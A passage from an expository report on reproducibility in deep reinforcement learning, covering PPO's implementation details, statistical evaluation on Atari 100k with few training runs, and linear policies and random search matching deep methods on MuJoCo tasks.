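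The program sets the starting weights by drawing random matrices with perpendicular rows or columns and multiplying each by a constant. ICLR Blog Track's *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) gives the constants as √2 for the hidden layers, 1 for the value network's output and 0.01 for the policy's output. The 0.01 keeps an untrained policy's actions centred near zero in every state. A pendulum controller, for example, would start by trying small pushes equally in both directions.

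On MuJoCo tasks, annealing lowers the learning rate linearly from 0.0003 to zero at the planned end of training. Late updates barely change the policy, which gives a good policy some protection from a bad batch. Because the schedule depends on the planned length of training, two runs can have different learning rates after a million steps if one researcher planned to stop there and the other to continue.

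Engstrom and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of these four changes, each switched on or off, on Humanoid and Walker2d. They tuned the learning rate for each combination and trained five agents at the best value. Reward scaling, initialization and annealing each made a marked difference, and the highest scores needed all three. Value clipping showed no such benefit. The team lacked the computing power to include the other five changes, so they did not estimate what each of those contributes.

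### Giving TRPO the same extras

Engstrom and colleagues also trained PPO without the extras and TRPO with them, to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the extras. Each mean below comes from at least 80 agents, compared with five in the 2017 experiments. Brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with extras | 3,292 (3,157 to 3,426) | 2,513 (2,391 to 2,632) | 806 (785 to 827) |
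| PPO without extras | 2,735 (2,602 to 2,866) | 2,142 (2,008 to 2,279) | 674 (656 to 695) |
| TRPO with extras | 3,050 (2,976 to 3,126) | 2,466 (2,381 to 2,549) | 1,030 (979 to 1,083) |
| TRPO without extras | 2,791 (2,709 to 2,873) | 2,043 (1,948 to 2,136) | 586 (576 to 596) |

The standard PPO program, which includes the extra code, beats plain TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. Removing the extras from PPO leaves it 56 points behind TRPO on Walker2d, but still ahead by 99 on Hopper and 88 on Humanoid. Adding them to TRPO instead leaves PPO ahead by 242 on Walker2d and 47 on Hopper, but behind by 224 on Humanoid. In both comparisons the extras account for more than half of PPO's lead on every task, although in the second they account for only 259 of the 501 points on Walker2d.

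Engstrom and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the choice of algorithm has no significant effect when both algorithms use the extras or neither does, but their own intervals contradict it. With extras, TRPO scored 1,030 on Humanoid and PPO scored 806, and the intervals are far apart. Without extras, the order reversed and PPO scored higher, again with no overlap. PPO also led clearly on Walker2d when both had the extras.

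Part of TRPO's 224-point lead, with its score of 1,030, may come from more extensive tuning. The researchers used PPO's extras as they found them in OpenAI Baselines, but for TRPO they searched for a good combination and added a schedule that changes the KL limit during training. The comparison without extras avoids this problem, and PPO leads there by 88 points, a smaller but still clear difference.

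### PPO without clipping

If the extras matter so much, clipping may matter little. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by removing clipping from PPO and searching for the best combination of extras. The unclipped version scored 2,867 on Walker2d, 2,371 on Hopper and 831 on Humanoid. Its intervals overlap those of standard PPO on Hopper and Humanoid. On Walker2d it scored 425 points lower than standard PPO, and the intervals do not overlap. The finding that clipping makes little difference therefore holds for two of the three tasks.

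In 2017, by contrast, Schulman and colleagues had found that clipping made a large difference. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result 1, and averaged over seven tasks with three seeds each. Clipped PPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ scored 0.82, and the unclipped version scored −0.39, largely because it did very badly on HalfCheetah. Versions that penalized KL divergence instead of clipping scored between 0.62 and 0.74.

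The learning rate probably explains much of the disagreement. Schulman and colleagues searched over the clipping range and the strength of the penalty, but kept the other hyperparameters fixed. Engstrom and colleagues retuned the unclipped version and settled on policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower than PPO's. Like clipping, small steps can help keep the new policy near the old one. On this reading, clipping's main benefit is that training tolerates larger steps and less careful tuning. That is useful even if a thorough hyperparameter search can often reach the same score without clipping.

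Two studies fit this explanation, though neither tests it directly. In *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* (2025), removing clipping alone led to lower and less stable rewards. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) reports the opposite failure, where learning stalled because the policy could hardly change with $\varepsilon$ at 0.001 instead of 0.2.

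### An earlier case: action-dependent baselines

Two years before the PPO study, another team traced other reported gains to code. Several teams had changed the reference level $b_k$ in the policy-gradient formula, which researchers call a baseline (unrelated to a baseline method in a comparison). They let it depend on the action as well as the state, added a correction term to keep the gradient estimate right on average, and reported less noise and faster learning.

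In *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) split the noise in the gradient into three parts: the states the agent visits, the action it samples, and everything that happens afterwards. An action-dependent baseline can reduce only the noise from the action. On Humanoid, with ordinary discounted returns, later events contributed far more noise than the action did. With a smoother advantage estimate, a perfect action-dependent baseline would have helped, but learned ones did no better than learned baselines that used only the state.

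The team then read the published code to find out where the gains had come from. The code for one method, Q-Prop, divided the main part of the gradient by a standard deviation but not the correction term, so the two parts no longer matched and the estimate was biased. Over ten seeds on HalfCheetah and Humanoid, the published code beat TRPO. Once Tucker and colleagues divided both parts, it did about as well as TRPO. Four of Q-Prop's five authors were on Tucker's team.

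Another group had reported noise reductions of up to a millionfold. Tucker and colleagues found that the group's value network fitted the data poorly, and that adding an ordinary state-only baseline to the same program reduced the noise about as much. The code for a third method, LAX, measured the noise of an estimate that neither of the compared methods used, and a bug gave LAX a different advantage estimate from the method it was compared with. After both problems were fixed, LAX showed no improvement on the continuous-control tasks.

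Q-Prop's code did learn faster than TRPO, but for a reason the paper did not give. A team that correctly implemented the method from the paper would not have reproduced the gain and might have blamed its own programming. Tucker and colleagues stress that they could not have found the cause without Q-Prop's open-source code.

### Fifty choices and 250,000 agents

Testing one change at a time can mislead, because the best value for one setting often depends on the others. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, tried to avoid this problem by training more than 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. They put over 50 implementation choices into one program, grouped those likely to interact, and drew random combinations within each group. They then compared options by the 95th percentile of their scores, which is roughly the score a researcher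 could expect to reach after trying 20 combinations of the other settings.

Their most surprising result was that smaller initial weights in the policy's last layer raised performance on Humanoid by 66%, though papers rarely mention this choice. Observation normalization, which Engstrom and colleagues had left out of their full ablation, was crucial on every task except Hopper. Value clipping hurt performance at every threshold.

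Annealing helped on four tasks, but the gain was very small except on Ant, a four-legged body, where it reached 15%. Engstrom and colleagues had found a larger effect. The scoring may explain some of the difference, because Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over all of training, while Engstrom and colleagues used final rewards, which improve more when the last updates are steadier.

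PPO's objective came first on four of the five tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. TRPO was not tested, so this result does not show which of the two is better. The plain policy gradient did worse on all five tasks, and Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude that keeping the new policy near the old one is crucial. The good scores of unclipped PPO are compatible with this conclusion, because it still uses the probability ratio and took small steps. The plain policy gradient does not correct for its data coming from an older policy.

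The two studies also got different results from normalizing the value network's targets on Walker2d. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it hurt performance, whereas a form of it had helped in the earlier study. They suspect the results differ because they had switched off value clipping. If so, the effect of one detail depends on which others are in use, and no ranking of these details will hold for every program.

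### Does it matter why a method works?

The ICLR Blog Track inventory, by Huang and colleagues, lists 37 details that make up a full description of PPO. Of these, 13 apply to every task, 9 to Atari, 9 to continuous control, 5 to networks with memory and 1 to actions with several discrete parts. Some, such as the clipped objective, are part of the published theory. Others are obscure. One routine presses the fire button at the start of certain Atari games, and nobody at DeepMind or OpenAI seems to know where it came from.

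OpenAI also kept revising the official code. PPO's score on Breakout was 274.8 in the 2017 paper, 114.3 in the benchmark for a 2018 revision, and 409.3 when Huang and colleagues ran the final version. They then implemented all the relevant details in their own program and closely matched the official results, which suggests that the list is nearly complete.

Many practitioners see nothing wrong with an algorithm that depends on such details. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general introduction, concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". Huang and colleagues defend the clipped objective because it performs about as well as TRPO's and needs less computation. This is a good answer for someone who wants a working robot controller. The full PPO program beat plain TRPO on all three of Engstrom and colleagues' tasks, and the source of the advantage doesn't affect how well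 the controller works.

The source of PPO's gain matters to the next researcher. Showing that the whole program works doesn't show that it works because clipping keeps the policy close to the old one. Testing that explanation requires comparing versions that differ only in the clipping and are tuned with equal care. A researcher who accepts the explanation too easily may spend years refining the wrong component. Someone who writes a new objective into the PPO program also inherits its unreported extras, and can beat plain TRPO even if the new objective contributes nothing.

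This problem persists. Hundal and colleagues found 23 papers published between 2017 and 2024 that treated different implementations of an algorithm as interchangeable. But some researchers have changed their programs in response to the ablations. *Bi-Level Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (2025) leaves out value clipping and annealing, citing evidence that value clipping does not help and annealing helps only a little. Among the methods derived from PPO for language models, *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) removes the clipping in PPO's policy objective.

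*Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO* (Mahmoud and Kaabouch, 2026) isolates the effect of the clipping rule better than the original comparison with TRPO did, because it changes only that rule and leaves the rest of the PPO program alone. The clipping range varies with the probability of the action and the size of its advantage. One variant did best on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, and a different variant did best on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Standard PPO remained competitive on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. Mahmoud and Kaabouch suggest that adaptive clipping helps most on harder tasks, but results from three small tasks, with different variants winning on two of them, are weak evidence for a general rule.

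## Atari 100k: how a handful of training runs misleads

A researcher who trains each method only a few times can misjudge which one is best, even when everyone uses the same code and settings. The most thorough measurements of this problem come from Atari 100k, a benchmark short enough for one team to repeat its experiments a hundred times.

### Twenty-six games, two hours each

The best Atari agents of the late 2010s needed the equivalent of weeks of play to learn games that people pick up in minutes. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) set a budget closer to a person's. Their agent could take about 100,000 actions in each game. The program repeats each action for four frames, so this comes to 114 minutes of play. The usual Atari budget is 200 million frames, about 500 times as much. They chose 26 games in which either their own method,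 SimPLe, or a tuned version of Rainbow (an improved DQN) did better than random play within the budget, so the benchmark leaves out games that neither method could begin to learn.

Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to *human-normalized scores*:

$$\text{normalized score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random play}}{\text{human} - \text{random play}}$$

On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the raw scores used as references. In Breakout, these are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for the human, so an agent with 17 points gets a normalized score of 0.53. In Boxing, they are 0.1 and 12.1, so an agent with 75 points gets 6.24. In Seaquest, where the human reached 42,054.7, an agent with 500 points gets 0.01.

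The Boxing score alone would add 0.24 to an average over 26 games, however badly the agent played the other 25. To avoid this, papers usually averaged the runs for each game and reported the median of the 26 averages.

One run of a method means training 26 networks, one per game, and each takes three to five hours on a graphics processor. Five runs take 16 to 27 days of processor time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that most papers on the benchmark used three or five runs, and a few used ten or twenty. Kaiser and colleagues used five, and noticed that the best run was often much better than the average.

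The medians in these papers nevertheless gave a clear ranking. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), which introduced SPR, reports 0.144 for SimPLe, 0.161 for DER, 0.175 for CURL, 0.204 for OTR, 0.268 for DrQ and 0.415 for SPR. DER and OTR are versions of Rainbow retuned for short training, and CURL, DrQ and SPR also build on Rainbow.

### A hundred runs per method

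Agarwal and colleagues trained DER, OTR, CURL, DrQ and SPR 100 times each on all 26 games. They then simulated published experiments by drawing a small set of runs at random from each hundred and computing the set's median score, repeating this 100,000 times per method. The medians varied widely, and several published values were well above or below the average for their method.

The median also shifted systematically with the number of runs. For SPR, the average median from five runs differed from the one for 100 runs by 0.03, about 36% of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over DrQ in these experiments. The published lead was 0.147, but the two leads aren't fully comparable. DrQ's original code made 5% of its moves at random during testing, while Agarwal and colleagues used the standard, much lower rate for the 0.08 comparison.

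A made-up example with three games shows how such a shift arises. A method always scores 0.2 in the first game and 0.4 in the second, and in the third it scores either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The true averages are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.4. With a single run, the median is 0.2 if the method scores 0 in the third game and 0.4 if it scores 1, or 0.3 on average. Averaging the medians from many one-run experiments would still give 0.3. The result gets closer to 0.4 only if each experiment includes more runs.

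Agarwal and colleagues estimated that medians on Atari 100k require 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that experimenters commonly believed were enough. In one test, they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, it took 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. When they left the scores unchanged, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

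Using only a few runs can hide a real improvement or suggest a false one. With five runs each, the 95% interval for SPR's lead over DrQ ran from −0.09 to 0.18. SPR's advantage over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more.

### Which rankings changed

OTR's published score was higher than DER's (0.204 versus 0.161), but with 100 runs of each, DER looked like the better method. CURL's published score was also higher than DER's, but the new experiments strongly favoured DER.

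The CURL result had more to do with how its developers scored their 20 runs than with the number of runs. They tested each agent ten times during training and reported the highest score. If an agent's tests fluctuate around 0.2, the highest of ten will almost certainly exceed 0.2, even if the agent learned nothing between tests. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, it did far better than CURL's published result. For another method, SUNRISE, the published scores came from the best of eight hyperparameter settings, chosen separately for each game. Scoring DER by that rule removed much of SUNRISE's apparent gain.

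The case against OTR is weaker. No public code existed for DER or OTR on this benchmark, so Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own. They also changed DER to add up the rewards from 10 steps instead of 20 before relying on the network's prediction of the rest. The reversal may therefore come partly from a better DER rather than from lucky runs in the original comparison.

They reanalyzed existing results on six robot-control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies, mostly using individual runs supplied by each method's developers. Most of the methods did not consistently rank above the ones their developers had claimed they beat. Many of the intervals overlapped, though overlap alone doesn't show that two methods are equal. Comparing two methods requires an interval for the difference between them, which can exclude zero even when the separate intervals overlap.

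### Reading a small set of runs

Few teams can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend ways to get more information from three to ten. The table below contains invented human-normalized scores for one method, with three runs on each of four games.

| Invented game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
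| D | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 |

The mean of the four averages is 1.75, although the method beat the human in only one game. The median is 0.45, halfway between the averages for games B and C. Neither number summarizes the table well, because doubling the scores in D would raise the mean to 3.25, and dropping all the scores in A to zero would not change the median.

The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools all twelve scores, drops the lowest three and the highest three, and averages the rest. Here the remaining scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, so the IQM is 0.47. A single odd run affects the IQM less than the median, because the IQM averages half of all the scores, while the median depends on the size of at most two game averages. For SPR, going from three runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 and the expected IQM by only 0.006.

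The IQM's drawback is that it ignores extreme scores. In the table it drops every score from game D and two of the three from game A, so a method could collapse on its hardest games while its IQM fell only slightly. On the full Atari benchmark, several methods ranked differently depending on the summary statistic, and some newer methods that improved on average seemed to do worse in games where agents still trail humans.

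A *bootstrap interval* shows how far the IQM might have moved with other runs. The program draws three scores from each row at random, allowing repeats. One draw might be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 for A, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8 for B, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 for C, and 3, 9 and 9 for D. Its IQM is 0.53. After thousands of draws, the program discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the IQMs, and the range of the rest is the 95% interval.

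The method can use only observed scores, which is a serious weakness with three runs of one game. Three runs on each of 26 games give it 78 scores, and bad luck in one game tends to offset good luck in another. Agarwal and colleagues checked this with 200 runs of DER. With ten runs, intervals for the IQM over all games were about as reliable as their stated confidence level, but with three they were too narrow. Intervals for a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 were not enough.

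A *performance profile* shows, for every possible score, the share of runs that did better, so there is no need to choose one summary. In the invented table, 8 of 12 runs scored above 0.25, 5 above 0.5 and 3 above 1. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, that method is better at every level, but on real benchmarks the curves usually cross. On the full Atari benchmark, for example, a method called IQN had more runs than Rainbow above a normalized score of 2, but fewer above lower thresholds.

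### Choosing the number of runs in advance

These tools describe runs that a team already has. *Power analysis* estimates how many it will need. In the standard approximation, the number of runs per method is

$$n \approx \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference the team wants to detect, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across runs. The constant $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, or 1.64 if the test looks only for an improvement. The constant $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for a 20% risk of missing a real difference. Because $\Delta$ is squared, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs.

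Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. Five pilot runs of each gave averages of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. A t-test on the difference of 1,382 gave p = 0.1. If that were the true difference, a one-sided test with five runs of each variant would miss it 51% of the time, and a two-sided test would miss it more often. The sample-size formula gives nine runs of each for a one-sided test, and the exact calculation, which allows for uncertainty in the standard deviations, gives ten. With ten new runs of each, the difference was 1,633 and p fell to 0.0037.

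The standard deviations in the formula come from the pilot runs, and five runs are too few to estimate them well. Colas and colleagues give a case in which the correct answer is 17 runs, but a plausible underestimate from a five-run pilot would lead the team to plan for seven. They recommend pilots of at least 20 runs, which is more than most published studies use in total. The difference measured in the pilot is also a poor choice for $\Delta$, because luck may have inflated it. A better choice is the smallest improvement the team would care about.

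Colas and colleagues also measured false alarms by repeating the 2017 split-seed test with 1,000 random splits. With five runs on each side, a bootstrap test found a "difference" between DDPG and itself about 10% of the time, twice the intended rate. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spreads, stayed closer to 5%. They therefore prefer the t-test, while Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests because a yes-or-no answer hides the size of the improvement and leads readers to treat "not significant" as "no effect". The two recommendations partly concern different problems, since the t-test compares two methods on one task and the bootstrap intervals combine results from many tasks.

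### Failed runs and the average

Power analysis of this kind assumes that a mean and a standard deviation describe the runs reasonably well, which isn't true when a method either works or fails. Suppose 30% of all runs fail. The probability that five runs include no failure is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and with three runs it is about 34%. About one in six teams that did five runs would publish only good ones and have no reason to suspect a problem. A team needs nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

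Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found such methods in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience, 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks, and scored each run by its average return over all of training. On pendulum swing-up, close to the task described at the start of this report, about 30% of PPO runs failed, with scores near zero after ten million steps. On other tasks the scores formed a skewed hump or two separate groups. A statistical test found significant departures from the bell-shaped normal distribution in about 68% of cases. With 100 runs the test can detect even mild departures, so these cases are not all as extreme as the pendulum.

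Tanaka and Mahmood object that many papers report only a confidence interval for the average, which narrows with more runs even though the scores of individual runs stay just as spread out. Such an interval can show whether PPO has a higher average than SAC, but not what a single run is likely to score. Suppose 70% of runs score 800 and 30% score 0. The average is 560, although no run scores close to that. With 100 runs, the 95% interval extends from about 487 to 633, and with 10,000 runs from about 553 to 567.

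Other summaries of these numbers are little better at showing the failures. The standard deviation is 367, so a band of one standard deviation around the mean goes down only to 193 and misses every failure. Tanaka and Mahmood found the same omission in the real pendulum results. The IQM of 100 such runs would be 720, because dropping the lowest quarter removes 25 of the 30 failures.

Tanaka and Mahmood propose reporting the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs' scores as a share of the task's possible range. For the invented scores, on a scale from 0 to 1,000, this is 80%, and it does not shrink with more runs. Averaged over 21 tasks, it was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, a method that plans with a learned model. The largest value in their supervised-learning experiments was 5%. A small spread can also mean that all the runs failed, so they left out another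 27 tasks on which at least one algorithm scored poorly even in its better runs.

The percentile range can also mislead when there are few runs. If none of five runs happens to fail, the range will be narrow, with no indication that the sample may have missed failures. Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which is safer because it widens when there are few runs, though Tanaka and Mahmood consider it harder to interpret.

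A trained agent's score also varies from game to game. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games with ten seeds per algorithm, then had each trained agent play 100 games. On Breakout, one group of agents averaged 209.3 with a standard error of only 3.2, yet their scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. On Q*bert, agents trained with A2C, another policy-gradient method, averaged 2,425, but that score was among the rarest because their games split into low-scoring and high-scoring clusters.

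Playing more games with a trained agent takes far less compute than training another, so Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of scores. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in randomly generated grid worlds, separately estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from training seeds, maps and chance in individual test episodes. Adding seeds, maps or test episodes reduces a different part of that variation in each case.

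### A hundred runs or twenty ideas

Agarwal and colleagues did 18,200 training runs, counting each game separately, which took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of graphics processor time. At that rate, evaluating one new method with 100 runs per game would take about a year of processor time. The same time would be enough to try 20 methods with five runs per game.

There is a reasonable case for trying the 20, since most new ideas fail and a researcher wants to find that out with few runs. If the scores are roughly normal, five runs per method have about an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as two standard deviations. Requiring 100 runs for every paper would also shut out small university groups and leave only a few companies able to test new methods.

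The danger comes from choosing among the 20 afterwards. If none is better than the baseline and each test has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that at least one looks significantly better is 64%. At the 10% rate that Colas and colleagues measured for the bootstrap test, the chance is 88%. The winner will usually look better than it is, and other groups may use far more computing power building on it than the original team saved.

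Separating exploration from confirmation removes much of the conflict. A team with 100 runs available could try 15 ideas with five runs each, then give the most promising one 25 fresh runs and report only those 25 as its result. Sharing individual runs also helps. Agarwal and colleagues published all of theirs, so others can compare against 100 runs of SPR without training it again, if they use the same test settings.

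For reinforcement learning on language models, where a run can cost much more, *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that establishing a gain of five percentage points takes 16 seeds per configuration, and that a gain of two points takes about 100, which it says almost nobody runs.

Atari researchers have adopted the new statistics more readily than larger samples. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports IQMs with bootstrap intervals from five runs per game, and from three when it tests parts of the method. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces another learning method, also uses five. It reports a score of 180 for SPR on Bank Heist, with an interval from 34 to 432, or 0.03 to 0.57 in human-normalized terms.

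Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, compare a strong Atari 100k method, BBF, with a version that averages the predictions of five networks. The IQM rises from 0.84 to 0.96, and they publish intervals and performance profiles as Agarwal and colleagues advised. The new version wins in 15 of the 26 games, only two more than an even split, and Feigenbaum and colleagues call the improvement modest. They used five runs per game, and each run of the new version took about eight times as much computing as a run of BBF. To make this feasible, they gave both methods a quarter of the updates per step with which BBF performs best, expecting that more updates would help the new version too.

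## Random search on simulated robots: simple methods that matched deep reinforcement learning

More runs make a ranking of methods more reliable, but they don't show whether the task needs complex methods. In 2017 and 2018, two groups tested this by training much simpler policies on the MuJoCo robots. If a simple method scores as well as a complex one, the scores are not evidence that the extra complexity helps.

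### A hundred weights instead of thousands

In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (2017), Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues replaced the neural network with a linear policy, in which each motor torque is a weighted sum of the observations plus a constant. HalfCheetah has 17 observations and six motors, so its linear policy has 102 weights and six constants. Henderson and colleagues' code comparison used a network with two layers of 64 units, which has about 5,700 weights.

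They also tried a slightly richer policy, which they call RBF (radial basis function). It passes the observations through sine functions with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only a linear layer on top. They trained both kinds of policy with a policy-gradient method closely related to TRPO, using three seeds, and took the scores of TRPO-trained networks from OpenAI's website. The table gives the simple policies' scores with random exploration switched off.

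| Task | Linear | RBF | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The RBF policy outscored the network on five tasks, but on only three when its exploration noise was left on. The linear policy outscored the network only on Swimmer but came within 14% of its score on every other task. The network's score of 131 on Swimmer is close to the return that Henderson and colleagues saw from agents that curled up and flailed, so the network may never have learned to swim.

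The gaits were brittle. The standard tasks start every episode with the robot in nearly the same pose, and most end the episode when it falls, so the policy learns from only a narrow range of situations. Walker2d walked well from an upright start, but a small push could knock it over, and it couldn't get up. Swimmer couldn't turn back once its heading changed.

Rajeswaran and colleagues then redesigned the tasks. They started some Walker2d episodes with the robot lying on the ground, changed the rules so that falling no longer ended an episode, and adjusted the rewards and physics to match. The robots learned to get up as well as walk. In tests with half-second pushes that were absent from training, removing the rule about falling was not enough by itself, and training from varied starting states gave the best results.

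The harder Walker2d task also showed a weakness of linear policies that the original task was too narrow to reveal. An RBF policy with 500 sine functions did best, followed by the network. The linear policy got up and moved forward but walked less efficiently.

### How the random search works

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, kept the linear policy and dropped the policy gradient as well. Their method, Augmented Random Search (ARS), works as follows:

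1. Set all the weights to zero.
2. Draw a number of random directions, each a list of random numbers with one entry per weight.
3. For each direction, run one episode with the weights moved slightly along it and one with them moved equally far the opposite way.
4. Keep the directions in which the better of the two episodes scored highest.
5. Move the weights towards the better side of each remaining direction, by an amount proportional to the difference in return.
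6. Update the running mean and spread of every observation, which the program uses to put all observations on the same scale, and return to step 2.

The fifth step is

$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \frac{\alpha}{b\,\sigma_R}\sum_{k=1}^{b}\big(r_k^{+}-r_k^{-}\big)\,\delta_k$$

Here $M$ is the table of weights, $\alpha$ is the step size, $b$ is the number of directions kept and $\delta_k$ is one of those directions. $r_k^{+}$ and $r_k^{-}$ are the returns on its positive and negative sides, and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation of all the returns in the sum. If HalfCheetah collects 900 on the positive side and 500 on the negative side, the bracket is +400 and the weights move towards the positive side. A single random direction gives a poor estimate of the gradient, but the weighted average over many directions approximates it.

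A policy-gradient method usually makes a random change to every torque and then must estimate which changes helped. Augmented random search (ARS) changes the policy's weights once and holds them fixed for a whole episode, so it can attribute the episode's entire return to that one change. It needs no value network and no record of individual actions.

Mania and colleagues report what ARS's own implementation details contribute. Dividing by $\sigma_R$ keeps the steps from growing. Without it, the steps on Humanoid would have become about a thousand times larger by iteration 300. With this change alone, ARS reached the score thresholds from earlier work on five tasks but failed on Humanoid, which also needed the rescaled observations. On Walker2d, it took 392,000 episodes to reach the threshold. Rescaling the observations cut this to 89,600, and dropping the worst directions cut it further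 to 24,000, still more than the 14,250 that TRPO needed.

### Scores from three seeds

Mania and colleagues first used three random seeds, as was common. The table compares ARS with PPO and SAC after the same amount of simulated experience.

| Task | Steps | ARS | Other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | PPO, about 110 |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | PPO, about 2,300 |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | PPO, about 1,900 |
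| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | PPO, about 3,500 |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | SAC, about 3,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | SAC, about 11,500 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | SAC, about 3,500 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | SAC, about 2,500 |

The table shows that random search with a linear policy was competitive on most of the tasks, which is surprising. It doesn't support Recht's (2018) claim, in his blog series *An Outsider's Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, that random search outperformed all other methods on these tasks. SAC scored more than twice as much as random search on HalfCheetah, and PPO learned Walker2d much faster.

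The comparison also favored ARS in two ways. Mania and colleagues tuned its hyperparameters on the same three seeds that they used for the scores, and they trained it on a modified reward. Four of the tasks give a bonus for every step without a fall. On Humanoid the bonus is 5 per step, so standing still for a thousand steps scores nearly 5,000. ARS tended to learn to stand still when trained with the bonus, so Mania and colleagues subtracted it in training and restored it for testing. They took the other methods' results from published papers, in which training had kept the bonus.

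The bonus also makes some older results look better than they are. Rajeswaran and colleagues had used a Humanoid threshold of 5,280, barely more than the return for standing still. Mania and colleagues used 6,000, and the best ARS policy reached 11,600, the highest score they had found in the literature.

ARS needed little compute. On a machine with 48 processors, it took a median of 21 minutes to reach a reward of 6,000 on Humanoid, or about 16 processor-hours. Evolution Strategies, a more elaborate random search from OpenAI that trains neural networks, took 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 processor-hours.

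### The same settings on a hundred seeds

ARS needed so little computation that Mania and colleagues could run a larger test, training it with 100 new seeds per task while keeping the tuned settings. It succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where the rate was only 20%. Some of the failed runs would have reached a high score with more training. Others got stuck with odd gaits, such as Humanoid hopping on one leg, walking backwards or moving in a swirl.

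On Walker2d, all three of the original seeds had reached the threshold. If each run has a 20% chance of success, all three would succeed less than 1% of the time. Unless the runs in the larger test were much shorter, the tuning had probably found settings that suited those three seeds. Mania and colleagues made this a main point in the version published at NeurIPS, *Simple random search of static linear policies is competitive for reinforcement learning* (2018), where they wrote that ARS looks as good as the best methods under the usual evaluation but worse under a fuller one.

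They also object to how researchers count experience. A paper may report that a method needs a million steps but leave out the steps used to choose its hyperparameters. In their thought experiment, a researcher fixes the random seed of a simple optimization problem and tries many step sizes until one happens to reach the answer in a single step. Reporting that the method needs one step would be absurd, because it would need more on a new problem. They recommend tuning hyperparameters on some problem instances and testing on others. The same concern later led researchers to test game-playing agents on new levels.

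Recht's blog post concluded that "these MuJoCo demos are easy" and that conferences shouldn't accept or reject papers over them. He attributed the ease partly to the simulator, which smooths contact between the feet and the ground to speed up computation. Real contact is abrupt, and he doubted that the gait that scored 11,600 would work on a real robot.

Mania and colleagues proposed testing algorithms on the linear quadratic regulator, a better-understood, classical control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise. When the dynamics are known, researchers can calculate the best controller exactly and measure how far a learned one falls short. On one unstable example with three state variables, ARS found nearly optimal controllers, but it used orders of magnitude more data than estimating the dynamics and then calculating a controller.

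### Planning in the simulator

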